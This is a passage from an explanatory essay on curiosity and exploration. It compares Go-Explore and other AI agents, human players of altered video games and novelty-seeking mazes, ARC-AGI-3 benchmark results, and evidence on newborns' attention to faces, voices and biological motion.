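In the robot arm task, by contrast, the novelty reward was based on the right things, including whether the gripper held the object, but the agent could not repeat a grasp reliably enough to build on it. Detachment and derailment are failures of memory and control, so knowing better which features matter would not have fixed them. An archive and a reliable way to return to archived states can fix them, but they don't determine which differences between states warrant separate cells.

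In Atari, the researchers answered that question by hand. Intelligent Go-Explore used a language model to answer it, and GLoW used an answer based partly on the score. If the cells recorded the positions of pebbles on a beach, Go-Explore would keep a record of every arrangement it found and keep returning to the ones it had seen least.

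## People playing unfamiliar games

People start a new game with the kind of knowledge about keys and doors that Ecoffet and colleagues wrote into Go-Explore by hand. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much this knowledge helps by changing a game piece by piece so that it no longer applied. People do less well in other experiments, which test whether they can also ignore noise.

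### One platform game with different pictures

The researchers built a small game modelled on Montezuma's Revenge. The player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and a pink monster, and earns the only reward by picking up a key and taking it to a door. Touching the monster, jumping on a spike or falling below the lowest platform restarts the game.

Dubey and colleagues recruited 120 people online for each version, and each person played only one. They told the players to finish as quickly as possible using the arrow keys, but did not tell them the goal. All versions had the same layout and shortest route. The table gives averages per player.

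| Version | What changed | Minutes | Deaths | Different states visited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Nothing | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
| Awkward ladders | Climbing requires pressing left and right in turn | 3.6 | 6 | 5,942 |
| Meanings masked | Plain coloured blocks replace the objects and ladders | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| Surfaces masked | Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 |
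| Meanings reversed | Dangers look like coins and ice cream, and the key and door look like dangers | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |
| Similarity removed | Surfaces masked, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 |
| Objects hidden | Meanings masked, and decoy blocks cover the platforms | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
| All object knowledge masked | All of the visual changes that hide information | about 20 | about 40 | about 27,000 |

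When plain blocks replace the game's pictures, players can no longer tell what things are for. Nearly everyone reached the key before the door in the original game, but only 42 of 120 people did with the blocks. Players of the original had therefore worked out the order of the task from the familiar pictures before they earned any reward. Reversing the meanings slowed people down even more, because the pictures then misled them.

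Masking the surfaces hid where the character could stand and climb, but left the key and the monster recognisable. Players were slow at first, but once they had identified one ladder, they could recognise the others by their texture. When the ladders no longer looked alike, players couldn't do this and stayed slow all the way to the top.

Two more versions did not change the pictures. One turned the game on its side, so that the character fell sideways, and the other reversed the arrow keys. Each raised the average time to about 3 minutes.

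With all visual knowledge masked, the players' paths looked almost random. Many people gave up, so the researchers raised the payment from $1 to $2.25. Many players said they could finish only by memorising the game.

### Why distinct things rank above keys and ladders

Dubey and colleagues rank the idea that visibly distinct things are worth visiting as the most important kind of object knowledge. Visual similarity comes second, then knowledge of what particular objects mean and allow, then knowledge of how to operate them.

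The ranking depends on comparing the right pairs of versions. Masking the meanings added 2.5 minutes to the original time. Players facing plain blocks could no longer tell which one was the key, but they could still see that there was something to investigate. The decoys removed that clue too and added another 3.4 minutes. Masking the surfaces added 2.9 minutes to the original time, and removing similarity added another 2.9.

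The order of the top two is less certain. Hiding objects and removing similarity led to almost the same times, and the researchers put objects first because players died more often when the objects were hidden. The decoy blocks covering the platforms hid the real objects, but they also gave a player who visits every distinct thing many more things to visit. Some of the delay may therefore come from following that rule rather than from losing it.

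The more general knowledge is also more basic. People must see a key as a separate object before they can recognise it as a key, so no version of the game could hide the objects but keep their meanings. Dubey and colleagues note that infants seem to acquire these kinds of knowledge in a similar order, beginning with a primitive notion of objects.

A preference for distinct things would not solve Byrnes's pebble problem, since a pebble is as distinct as a key. It works in this game because the designers put only a few objects on the screen and made most of them matter. On a beach, a person would also need some idea of which objects were useful.

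### A curious agent that gained nothing from the pictures

The full game was too hard for the learning agents of 2018, so the researchers compared people with an agent on a simpler game, in which a robot has to reach a princess. Forty people finished it in just under a minute, using about 3,000 actions. Another forty played with unfamiliar textures and needed about 2 minutes and 6,500 actions. An agent using the Intrinsic Curiosity Module took about 4 million actions in each version.

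The familiar pictures halved the effort for people but made little difference to the agent. The meanings of the pictures explain only a small part of the gap between people and the agent, because even with the unfamiliar textures, the agent needed about 600 times as many actions. People still knew about gravity and arrow keys, and they expected the game to have a goal.

The researchers also tested the agent on versions of the simpler game without meanings, distinct objects or recognisable surfaces, and found no significant change. When they removed visual similarity, the agent took nearly twice as long as in the original. They attribute this to its convolutional network, which applies the same pattern detectors across the whole image and so treats similar-looking things alike. The agent therefore had one useful prior, although nobody had given it any knowledge of keys or princesses. The published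 averages cover only runs in which the agent succeeded, so they leave out the time spent on failed runs.

This game contained no noisy television. A better noise filter would probably not have brought the agent much closer to human speed.

Models trained on human pictures and writing benefit from familiar meanings. *VLM-Guided Experience Replay* (2026) describes an agent that learns from its past experience, using a vision-language model to score which moments are worth studying again. The researchers changed only the images that the vision-language model received, for instance by drawing keys as lava, and left the agent's own view unchanged. The agent learned more slowly and succeeded less often. Abstract textures had a similar effect.

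*Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) reports a related test that replaced the meaningful names of objects. A system called Pinductor performed worse after the change. The performance of a second system, POMDP Coder, declined less and even improved in some environments, perhaps because the original names had been misleading. The new names did not hide what kind of game it was, since the language model still mentioned MiniGrid, a well-known family of grid worlds, in 48 of Pinductor's 50 runs.

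### A maze with fifty random pictures

Knowing where to look is a different ability from resisting noise. Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, tested the resistance of people with a maze made of pictures. Below each picture were three disks, and clicking one led to another picture. The maze had 61 places:

- Six places formed a path to the goals. At each one, one disk led forward and another led to a trap.
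- Two places were traps, and the only way out led back to the start of the path.
- Fifty places formed a random wing. One disk at the fourth place on the path led to a randomly chosen picture in the wing. From there, two disks led to another random picture, and the third always led back to the path.
- Three places were goals, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs.

Participants knew that the three goals were worth 2, 3 and 4 francs, and had to find a goal five times. They all found the same goal every time, because the chance of reaching either of the others was about one in a hundred million. The researchers randomly assigned that goal's value for each participant. After excluding six of the 63 people, they had 21 whose goal paid 2 francs, 19 whose goal paid 3 and 17 whose goal paid 4.

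During the first search, people learned to avoid the traps, but the share of their time spent in the random wing was about 14 percentage points higher in the second half of the search than in the first. After finding the goal, people in the 2-franc group searched longest and spent the most time in the wing. Their searches did not get shorter over the next four rounds.

The 2-franc group had a reason to keep looking, since they knew that better goals existed and could not know that these were practically out of reach. The 4-franc group is a cleaner test because they had already found the best goal. Some of them still spent time in the wing. The researchers excluded three people from this group as inattentive because they took more than three times the group's average number of actions. If any of the three were exploring the wing, the published results understate the distraction.

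Being lost does not explain why people kept entering the wing. When the researchers asked them afterwards to draw the connections between pictures, 30 of the 57 drew the whole path correctly, and each link appeared in at least three quarters of the drawings.

### Why the random wing stayed attractive

Modirshanechi and colleagues compared people's choices with simulated agents that sought one of three intrinsic rewards:

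- Novelty was −log(p), where p is the estimated frequency of the current picture among all those seen so far.
- Surprise was −log(q), where q is the estimated probability of the current picture given the previous picture and action.
- Information gain was the change in the agent's beliefs about how the maze was connected.

The researchers also tested an agent with no intrinsic reward. Novelty described people's choices best in all three groups, and information gain came second overall. The novelty model predicted more than 40% of choices in the first round and more than 60% in the fifth, compared with 33% by chance. It had 27 adjustable parameters. The researchers regard it as a summary of behaviour that may not match how people think.

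Novelty does not wear off in the wing because it depends on relative frequency. If a player spent all their time there, each of the fifty pictures would appear on about one step in 50, so its novelty would be ln(50), or about 3.9. A place on the path that took up a fifth of a player's steps would have a novelty of only ln(5), or about 1.6. Even endless wandering would not make the random pictures as familiar as that place. An agent seeking information gain, however, would eventually lose interest in them.

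Novelty can also lead people to the goal. In *Novelty is not surprise*, Xu, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2021) used a smaller maze without a random wing. Twelve people took an average of 118 actions to first reach the goal, while random clicking would have taken about 10,000. Seeking novelty again explained their exploration better than seeking surprise or uncertainty. The traps soon became familiar while the places near the goal remained unfamiliar, so novelty drew people toward the goal. Whether seeking novelty helped depended on where the designers had put the unfamiliar pictures.

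### Four families of monsters, one of them unpredictable

A different experiment suggests that people can notice when they are not learning. In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021) analysed data from 382 people who played an online guessing game. On each turn, the player chose one of four monster families, saw a monster from that family and guessed which of two foods it liked. The game then showed whether the guess was right.

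In the easiest family, the monsters differed in one feature, which determined their favourite food. In the second, they differed in two features, but only one mattered. In the third, the food depended on both features together. In the fourth, the food was random.

Everyone practised each family 15 times and then made 250 free choices. The researchers told 196 people to learn as much as possible about all four families and prepare for a test. They told the other 186 to choose whatever they liked. The groups divided their free choices as follows:

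| Family | Told to learn | Free to choose |
|---|---|---|
| One feature | 20.6% | 33.0% |
| Two features, one relevant | 19.3% | 21.4% |
| Two features, both relevant | 23.2% | 22.2% |
| Random | 36.9% | 23.4% |

The people who were trying to learn therefore spent the most time on the family with nothing to learn. They could not have known this in advance, and a low score could also have meant that the rule was hard.

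Ten and colleagues then tested what guided each person's choices. Their model gave each family the value

value = a × recent success + b × recent learning progress,

where a and b differed from person to person. Success was the share of correct answers in the last 15 guesses. Learning progress was the absolute difference between the share correct in the first ten of those guesses and in the last nine. Using both signals gave the best model for 71% of the people told to learn and 74% of those free to choose. People were therefore sensitive to progress even when nobody had asked them to learn.

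The researchers separated people whose choices mainly followed progress from those who mainly sought families with low success rates. Among the progress-driven people, 64% mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35% of the error-driven people. Mastery meant 13 correct answers out of 15. The error-driven people increasingly chose the random family over the hardest learnable one, while the progress-driven people did so less or not at all. This fits the theory that tracking progress protects learners from noise. But the researchers sorted people by their behaviour during the game, so other differences between the groups may have contributed to the progress-driven people's success.

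When answers are random, luck alone makes the two shares differ by about 14 percentage points on average, so the model measures progress where there is none. On a family that the player always gets right, the difference is zero, so someone who followed this measure exactly would sometimes prefer the random family to one they had already mastered. A longer record of guesses would reduce this problem, but a person would take longer to notice real progress.

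### Why the two experiments seem to disagree

People were drawn to randomness in the maze, whereas many in the monster game seem to have used learning progress to avoid it. But the monster game players who were told to learn spent more time on the random monsters than on any other family, so the two results disagree less than they appear to.

The two kinds of randomness also differed. After the practice rounds, the random monsters were about as familiar as the others, and only their choice between two foods was unpredictable, like a coin toss. The random wing kept showing pictures the player had rarely seen. As Modirshanechi and colleagues point out, this was more like changing channels on a television than watching static. They also compare it to scrolling through videos on social media.

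In the monster game, players also learned after every guess whether they were right, so they could easily notice a lack of progress. Players in the maze were not scored on how well they predicted the next picture, and most of them were probably thinking about the money.

People can use learning progress and novelty together when deciding what to explore. Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2022), in *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, let people move freely between environments with learnable but noisy patterns. People were more likely to stay in an environment while they were making progress there. When they left, both expected progress and novelty influenced where they went next. Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty*, found that learning progress and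 novelty also guided 102 four-year-olds in a touchscreen game about hiding characters.

This combination would normally help a learner leave one subject and try another. It could fail in a place like the random wing, where a learner who leaves one thing always finds another that looks new.

### Finding what matters while still getting distracted

So people can find the structure a task needs without being robust to noise. The maze gives the most direct evidence, since many of the people who kept entering the random wing could later draw the path to the goal. Comparing them with Dubey and colleagues' players is less conclusive, because the two studies tested different people on different tasks.

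Prior knowledge may also affect how much people explore. In another game by Dubey and colleagues, 30 people saw a robot and a princess, which suggested an obvious goal. They went straight to the princess, which ended the game, and missed rewards hidden in the empty space. A randomly moving agent earned almost four times as much. By contrast, some people in the maze explored too much when the pictures gave no clue about where to go.

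An experiment could measure how well the same people find relevant structure and how well they ignore noise by adding a side room to the platform game. The room would show a new random picture on every visit and contain nothing that helped with the key or the door. Researchers could record how quickly each player finished and how long they spent in the side room, then repeat the test with the meanings of the objects masked. If players spent longer in the side room when they could not recognise the key, their knowledge of the task would have been helping them ignore the noise. If the time stayed the same, the two abilities would look more separate.

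### AI on games without instructions

In 2018, a curious agent needed about 4 million actions for a game that people finished in a few thousand. By late 2026, the best AI systems were learning some unfamiliar games in fewer actions than people.

The main test is the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a set of 135 turn-based games on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells. Players get no explanation of the controls, the rules or the goal. The designers excluded words, numbers and recognisable pictures such as keys, but kept objects, simple physics and things that seem to pursue goals. The games therefore lack much of what Dubey and colleagues removed by masking meanings, but keep the idea of distinct objects, which they ranked highest.

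Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation considered only games that at least two of them completed. Its statement that people can solve 100% of the games means that each game met this standard, so a typical person may still fail some of them. The score compares the number of actions that people and an AI need for each level:

level score = (human actions / AI actions)².

If people need 10 actions and the AI needs 100, the AI scores 1%. The formula caps the benefit of using fewer actions than people and gives later levels more weight. At the launch in March 2026, the highest score among leading AI models was 0.50%.

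Scores then rose quickly. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 30.16% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in July and 99.95% for OpenAI's GPT-6 in early September. In November, GPT-6.2 scored 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 97.72%. Other recent models scored far lower, including Claude Haiku 5.5 at 2.82% and xAI's Grok 4.7 at 10.05%.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how one of these models played. Astra wrote down the positions of objects, the rules it had inferred and its plans in its own compact notation. At its highest effort setting, it scored 62.7% when it had to carry information forward in visible notes, and 98.6% when the software also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves. With its reasoning preserved, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

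A system in a 2025 preview contest relied much more on exploration. Its network learned to predict which actions would change the screen, and these predictions guided its search for a winning combination. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that the system won with a score of 12.58%. The contest used only three hidden games, so this score is not directly comparable with the later ones.

The leading models also started with far more knowledge than a newly initialised curious agent. They were told that they were playing a game and should try to win, and they had learned about games from human writing. The foundation warns that training on many similar games could raise scores too. The results show that AI can now find the rules and goals of new games efficiently, but not that curiosity alone is enough.

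They also don't show whether these models resist noise, because the games are deterministic and nothing changes until the player acts. Adding a random wing like the one in the picture maze would test this, since every action taken there would lower the model's score.

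## What newborn infants attend to

Adults who play an unfamiliar game already know a great deal about objects and people, so their choices can't reveal which interests they were born with. Newborns have had almost no time to learn. If people attract infants only because there is so much to learn about them, the attraction should develop with experience, whereas an innate bias should be present from the first hour. Byrnes believes infants do have this bias from the start, and cites newborns' attention to faces and speech as evidence that curiosity needs direction.

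### Following a face in the first hour of life

Goren, Sarty and Wu (1975), in *Visual following and pattern discrimination of face-like stimuli by newborn infants*, tested 40 infants with a median age of nine minutes. The infants turned their eyes and heads further to follow a moving drawing of a face than to follow a blank head shape or either of two drawings with scrambled features. The delivery staff had worn partial face masks, so the infants had seen little of a real face.

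Psychologists mostly ignored this result, because one-month-old infants showed no preference for faces in other experiments. A preference that infants learn gradually should not be present at birth and absent a month later. Morton and Johnson (1991), in *CONSPEC and CONLERN*, tried to explain this discrepancy, and began by repeating the original study.

Researchers tested 24 newborns who were 37 minutes old on average, using three white, head-shaped cards: one with a face, one with a scrambled face and one left blank. Each infant lay on an experimenter's lap, surrounded by a large protractor. The experimenter held a card about 20 centimetres from the infant's face and moved it slowly to one side once the infant looked at it. She saw only the back, so she did not know which card the infant was following. The infants' eyes followed the face for 48 degrees on average, the scrambled face for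 40 and the blank card for 21.

Most of this effect came from having any features at all, which added 19 degrees. Arranging the features as a face added another 8.

A second experiment, with 41 newborns, tested how much of a face a pattern must contain for infants to follow it with their eyes. One card showed a face, one showed three dark squares in place of the eyes and mouth, one showed the same squares upside down, and one showed facial features in the wrong places. The infants followed the face further than the upside-down squares or the misplaced features. The difference between the face and the upright squares narrowly missed statistical significance, and Morton and Johnson suggest that three dark blobs may be enough. But the infants didn't follow the upright squares significantly further than the upside-down ones, so the experiment doesn't show how crude the pattern can be.

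The preference was not stronger in older infants, though it should have been if the infants had learned about faces within minutes. The correlation between age and preference was slightly negative (−0.20) among the 41 newborns and −0.50 in a later group of 20 infants, who were up to about 42 hours old.

### A mechanism that orients and a mechanism that learns

Morton and Johnson propose that two separate mechanisms control how infants respond to faces. CONSPEC contains some information about what members of the infant's own species look like, and works without the infant having seen any. This information only has to be accurate enough to pick out a parent's face from the other things an infant usually sees. CONLERN learns and remembers what particular faces look like.

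Their main argument for two mechanisms is that the preference develops differently in different tasks. They tested infants at 5, 10 and 19 weeks. In one task, a motor slowly turned the infant's chair away from a picture, so the infant had to keep turning back to see it. In the other, the infant looked at a still picture for as long as it liked.

| Age | Turning to keep a picture in view | Looking at a still picture |
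|---|---|---|
| 5 weeks | Turned furthest for the face | No preference |
| 10 weeks | No preference | Looked longest at the face |
| 19 weeks | No preference | Looked least at the face |

Only infants under about a month old clearly turned further for the face. This preference therefore fades before the preference in the looking task appears. A single mechanism that grew stronger or weaker with age would not produce this pattern.

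Morton and Johnson suggest that CONSPEC depends on older parts of the brain beneath the cortex, which turn the eyes towards things at the edge of vision. The cortex matures later and takes control of where the infant looks at around two months. By then it has learned about faces, because CONSPEC has kept directing the infant's gaze towards them.

In the simplest version of the theory, CONSPEC influences CONLERN only by turning the infant's head towards faces, and CONLERN learns about whatever the infant sees most. CONLERN could then be an ordinary learning system that becomes good at faces through practice. Morton and Johnson cite a study of dog-show judges as support. Most adults find faces unusually hard to recognise upside down, and judges with at least ten years' experience had similar trouble with upside-down dogs of the breed they judged.

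We would expect a learner that gets bored to lose interest in the face, as the 19-week-olds did. Morton and Johnson think that infants of this age already know faces so well that a still drawing shows them little that is new. When the two researchers made the drawing's features move, infants of about five months again looked longest at the face. But the loss of interest may be specific to crude drawings. *Development of Attention to Faces during the First 3 Years* reports that studies with still images consistently find a preference for faces after three and a half months of age.

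*The two-process theory of face processing* (Johnson, Senju and Tomalski, 2014) reviews two decades of further evidence. In one experiment, newborns with one eye patched preferred the face-like pattern only when it appeared towards the outer side of the uncovered eye's view, which feeds mainly into the pathway beneath the cortex. Adults also turn their eyes faster to face-like patterns than to upside-down ones, again only on the outer side. The pathway therefore seems to remain active throughout life, although researchers had assumed for years that it became inactive or had only indirect effects.

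### Whether newborns see a face or a top-heavy pattern

A face has more features in its upper half than in its lower half. Turati, Simion and colleagues (2002), in *Newborns' Preference for Faces*, suggest that newborns prefer any such "top-heavy" pattern. They showed pairs of head shapes, each with three black squares inside, to infants between one and four days old.

| First pattern | Second pattern | Average looking time | Infants who looked longer at the first |
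|---|---|---|---|
| Two squares above one, not face-like | The same kind of pattern upside down | 54 and 38 seconds | 13 of 16 |
| Face-like | Two squares above one, not face-like | 41 and 35 seconds | 9 of 15 |
| Not face-like, all squares in the upper half | Face-like, all squares in the lower half | 44 and 23 seconds | 12 of 15 |

The infants preferred a top-heavy pattern that did not look like a face, and they preferred squares near the top to a face-like arrangement near the bottom. When both patterns were equally top-heavy, the infants showed no significant preference. This experiment included only 15 infants, so it could easily have missed a small preference for the face, and Turati and colleagues advise caution about the result.

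Their account also explains an earlier result that had seemed to favour CONSPEC. Newborns have blurred vision, so they might look at faces because the large, dark features are easy to see. To test this, Kathleen Kleiner made a lattice-like pattern with the same amount of contrast as a face at every level of detail. Newborns still spent 69% of their looking time on the face. Morton and Johnson concluded that the arrangement of the features matters, but Turati and colleagues point out that the face was also much more top-heavy than the lattice.

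The top-heavy preference extends beyond drawings. In *Can a nonspecific bias toward top-heavy patterns explain newborns' face preference?*, Macchi Cassia, Turati and Simion (2004) found that this preference could also explain why newborns prefer photographs of real faces. They conclude that infants may not need an inborn tendency to look for the shape of a face.

Reversing the colours can distinguish the two accounts. If newborns only look for more elements at the top, white squares on a black head should work as well as black squares on a white one. If the bias exists to find faces, dark features should work better, because light usually comes from above and leaves the eyes and mouth in shadow. Johnson and colleagues report that Teresa Farroni's group ran this test and found a preference for upright faces only when the features were dark. A preference for more elements at the top therefore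 cannot fully explain the bias. A preference for dark areas in the upper half of a lighter shape would still fit the result, and would not require newborns to have a mental picture of a face.

*Face Processing in Early Development*, a 2022 review, describes another test, which uses face masks. A mask leaves the dark eye region visible, so CONSPEC should still respond. A top-heavy bias should also produce a response, unless the infant treats the upper edge of the mask as the bottom of the face. In that case, the forehead and eyes would no longer form a top-heavy pattern. Johnson and colleagues also note that nobody has yet varied the position of the elements within the shape separately from their position in the infant's field of view, or tracked newborns' eyes precisely enough to do so.

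This dispute is about how specific the bias is, and neither side attributes the bias to curiosity. Turning a pattern upside down does not change how much there is to learn from it. A reward for learning progress would therefore give an infant no reason to prefer a pattern of two squares above one over the inverted version.

Curiosity could still explain this preference in two ways. Newborns may see the upper part of their view more clearly, as Turati and colleagues suggest, and so have more to learn from patterns with more detail there. Or the infants may already have become interested in faces, since they had up to four days to look at them. Turati and colleagues accept that their experiments cannot show whether the preference is innate. Early experience is a weaker explanation for the results of Goren and colleagues, who tested infants at nine minutes old.

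### Movement and eye contact

Newborns are also sensitive to how living things move. Simion, Regolin and Bulf (2008), in *A predisposition for biological motion in the newborn baby*, showed two-day-old infants animations made only of moving dots. In one, the dots marked the joints of a walking hen. The infants looked at it longer than at randomly moving dots or at the same hen upside down.

Comparing the upright hen with the upside-down hen is more informative than comparing it with random dots. Random dots are unpredictable, so any learner that resists noise should prefer the hen. But the upside-down hen moves just as regularly as the upright one, and the infants had presumably never seen a hen, so resistance to noise would not explain a preference between the two. In the simulated room with the moving spheres, by contrast, only the animate movement was both difficult and learnable.

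According to *The Development of Attentional Biases for Faces in Infancy*, a 2018 review, newborns also prefer open eyes to closed ones and faces that look at them to faces that look away. Johnson and colleagues think a crude detector could produce these preferences without any detailed inborn knowledge of faces, because a direct gaze puts dark pupils against white in roughly the right places.

Experience then changes how infants respond to eyes. *Infant neural sensitivity to eye gaze depends on early experience* compared sighted infants of blind parents with infants of sighted parents, and found that the infants' brain responses to gaze depended on how much they had communicated through eye contact. Newborns also learn about faces quickly. Morton and Johnson cite a study in which infants less than two days old on average spent about 60% of their looking time on their mother's face and the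 rest on a stranger's. They think the infants may have recognised her hair or the outline of her head.

### Speech, which infants hear before birth

The evidence for an inborn interest in speech is weaker. In *Listening to language at birth* (2007), Vouloumanos and Werker gave newborns a dummy that played sounds when they sucked on it. The infants sucked more to hear speech than to hear artificial sounds with similar timing and pitch. In *The tuning of human neonates' preference for speech* (2010), Vouloumanos and colleagues found that newborns listened about equally to speech and rhesus monkey calls, but that infants preferred speech by three months. Any inborn bias may therefore favour a broad range of animal voices.

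Newborns have heard voices in the womb, so testing them in their first hour does not rule out learning about voices. Silvestri, Polver and colleagues (2025), in *Newborns' attention to socio-emotional prosodic cues from voices*, measured sucking and found that newborns noticed unexpected changes in the emotional tone of a voice. Their responses depended on how much speech and music they had experienced before birth. Newborns also learn quickly after birth. In *Human neonates learn to recognize speech sounds on the first day*, after five hours of listening, infants could tell vowels from the same vowels played backwards.

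Crying may affect newborns more than speech does. *Newborn brains respond more strongly to crying than to speech, study finds* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a study published in July 2026 that linked the difference to the fact that newborns can cry but cannot yet speak. A stronger brain response does not necessarily mean that the infant pays more attention, so the study does not contradict a preference for speech over artificial sounds.

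For speech, Byrnes refers readers to Reynolds's *An attentional-bias account of language emergence* (2026). Reynolds argues that only humans develop language because evolution gave human infants a bias in attention, rather than special machinery for grammar. On this view, infants treat information as especially reliable when someone addresses them directly, with eye contact and the exaggerated rhythm that adults use with babies. The same bias would lead infants to imitate what they hear, so they would not need a separate drive to imitate.

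This bias would ignore a radio, whereas a simple speech detector would respond to it. The bias is still a theory, and Reynolds presents three tests that could prove it wrong: a study of newborns' preferences, a study of their brain activity, and a computer simulation that varies how strongly the bias acts. The paper therefore supports Byrnes by showing how an attention drive could lead to language, but it does not show that newborns have one.

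### Chicks that have never seen a hen

Researchers can control what an animal sees before a test much more strictly than what a human infant sees. Morton and Johnson took the idea of two mechanisms from work on domestic chicks by Gabriel Horn and colleagues. A newly hatched chick imprints on, or becomes attached to, the first conspicuous thing it sees. Chicks in a laboratory will imprint on almost any moving object larger than a matchbox, including a red box, but chicks on a farm reliably imprint on their mother.

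Horn's group damaged a region of the forebrain that chicks need for imprinting. Chicks trained on a red box lost most of their preference for it, but chicks trained on a stuffed hen kept most of theirs, so something other than learning was drawing them to the hen. The researchers then raised chicks in the dark and offered them a choice between a stuffed hen and jumbled pieces of one. The chicks approached the hen, as long as the features of its head and neck were arranged correctly. Other species of bird attracted them equally well.

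Chicks' preference for an intact hen over a jumbled one is strong evidence for a bias that needs no visual experience, because jumbling a hen does not obviously make it less interesting to a curious learner. The bias does need another kind of experience, since the preference appears only if the chick can move around between 12 and 36 hours after hatching. After that, a chick can still imprint on a red box, so the bias does not prevent it from learning other things. It only makes the chick more likely to be near a hen while it learns.

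*The Evolution of Social Orienting* tested chicks and human newborns with the same images. Despite being distantly related, both preferred a face to visual noise that matched it in some basic properties. Noise contains nothing to learn, so it is a poor comparison for separating a social bias from curiosity. *Face detection mechanisms*, a 2024 review, reports that young tortoises that have never seen a face also prefer face-like patterns. Tortoises do not care for their young, so the bias may have evolved for something other than finding a parent.

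Chicks have to follow their mother within days of hatching, whereas adults carry human infants and hold them close to their faces. A bias that is essential for a chick could therefore be only helpful for an infant.

### Monkeys raised without faces

Two experiments on monkeys tested what happens when a primate sees no faces for months, and they seem to contradict each other.

In the first study, by Yoichi Sugita (2008), the monkeys' human caregivers wore masks. According to Johnson and colleagues, the monkeys still clearly preferred pictures of faces to those of objects, and they liked human and monkey faces equally. Sugita then let some of the monkeys see only human faces for a month and others only monkey faces. Each group became much better at telling apart faces of the kind it had seen.

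Johnson and colleagues think this supports both halves of the theory. The monkeys' initial preference was too broad to distinguish species, as expected of CONSPEC, and experience then rapidly made their perception more specific.

In *Seeing faces is necessary for face-domain formation*, Arcaro, Schade and colleagues (2017) also raised monkeys without letting them see faces, but found no preference for faces. These monkeys looked mostly at hands, while other monkeys looked at faces. Brain scans showed that they had developed patches of cortex that respond to hands and other things, but not the patches that normally respond to faces. The researchers conclude that looking at faces is not innate. They think monkeys look at whatever is important in their surroundings, and that the cortex then specialises in what they look at.

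Arcaro and colleagues tested monkeys that were already months old, and the human preference for following faces fades within weeks. A defender of CONSPEC could therefore argue that the bias may have been present at birth and disappeared because the monkeys had no faces to learn. But Sugita's monkeys also went without faces for months and still showed the bias. Differences in the pictures, the tests or the animals' upbringing may explain the conflict, and both studies used few animals.

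Both experiments show that skill with faces requires experience. Arcaro and colleagues' result also suggests what attracts a young primate's attention when faces are missing. A masked caregiver's hands bring food and toys, and they move in complicated but meaningful ways. A monkey could become interested in them through rewards such as food, learning progress, or both. It would then be watching a person even though it had no inborn interest in hands.

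### Looking away from what is too simple or too complex

Infants do seem to direct their attention towards what they can learn, at least by the second half of their first year. Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin (2012), in *The Goldilocks Effect*, showed seven- and eight-month-olds sequences in which objects appeared from hiding places. Some sequences were repetitive and others varied. A simple statistical model estimated the probability of each event from the events before it. The researchers defined an event's complexity as

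complexity = −log(probability of the event).

In an invented example, the model starts with a count of one opening for each of three boxes. If the left box then opens six times in a row, the model gives it a 7/9 probability of opening next. Another opening on the left would carry 0.36 bits of information, while an opening on the right, with a probability of 1/9, would carry 3.2 bits. If each box had opened twice instead, the next opening would carry 1.6 bits whichever box it was. Infants were most likely to look away when an event's complexity, measured in these bits, was very low or very high.

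This resembles the idea that a curious learner avoids both darkness and static, but a preference for intermediate complexity differs from a preference for learning. Each toss of a fair coin carries 1 bit, however many tosses the infant has seen, so if 1 bit were the ideal amount, the infant would keep watching forever, even with nothing left to learn.

*Infants tailor their attention to maximize learning* (Poli, Serino and colleagues, 2020) measured learning more directly. Eight-month-olds watched sequences in which a shape appeared repeatedly in one of four places, some more likely than others. After each appearance, a model updated its estimate of these probabilities. The researchers used the size of the update as their measure of learning progress, although it is closer to what others call information gain. Infants were more likely to stop watching a sequence when the updates were small.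 An infant who followed this signal would eventually stop watching coin flips, because further flips would barely change the estimates.

These two studies show that infants' attention follows something like noise-robust curiosity. However, both deliberately used stimuli without people, so they do not show that this curiosity leads infants to people. The infants were at least seven months old and had lived among adults since birth. The evidence for a bias and the evidence for curiosity therefore come from different ages and different tasks, and no experiment described here puts the two in competition in the same newborns.

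### From a moving hand to the direction of a gaze

Even a very crude inborn cue can help a learner find something much more complicated. *From simple innate biases to complex concepts* (Ullman, Harari and Dorfman, 2012) demonstrated this with a program that learned to recognise hands and the direction of a person's gaze from ordinary, unlabelled videos. The program's only built-in cue to hands or gaze was a detector for "mover events", in which something moving touches something still and makes it move or change.

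The program learned in stages:

1. It looked for mover events. In videos of people handling objects, the thing that moves is usually a hand.
2. It stored images of these movers and learned what they look like. It could then find hands that were not moving anything.
3. It also learned where hands usually are in relation to the rest of the body, which helped it find hands in unfamiliar positions.
4. At the moment of contact, people tend to look at the object they are reaching for. The program used the direction from the face to the point of contact as a label for the direction of gaze.
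5. From many such examples, it learned to estimate where someone was looking from an image of the head alone.

The detector contains no information about skin, fingers or eyes. A ball that knocks over a block would also trigger it, but hands cause far more such events in a home. The cue therefore works for hands because of what infants usually see, just as a top-heavy pattern works for faces because few other things around a cradle have one.

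Ullman and colleagues also point out that hands and gaze matter a great deal to an infant but do not stand out statistically. Hands are small and constantly change shape, and an image of someone looking left differs very little from one of them looking right. In their comparisons, learning from mover events worked better than learning from other cues. This supports Byrnes's suspicion that a learner without direction could overlook what matters about people. However, the learning methods of 2012 were much weaker than today's, so a modern system might find hands without the mover cue.

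The program was given videos, and the cue determined which parts it learned from, with no curiosity involved. In an infant, a similar cue could affect where the eyes go next, and curiosity could keep them there as long as the infant was learning.

### How much has to be inborn

Explaining the evidence requires some inborn bias. Learning progress cannot easily explain why infants only minutes old follow a face further with their eyes than they follow the same features scrambled, or why chicks raised in the dark approach an intact hen.

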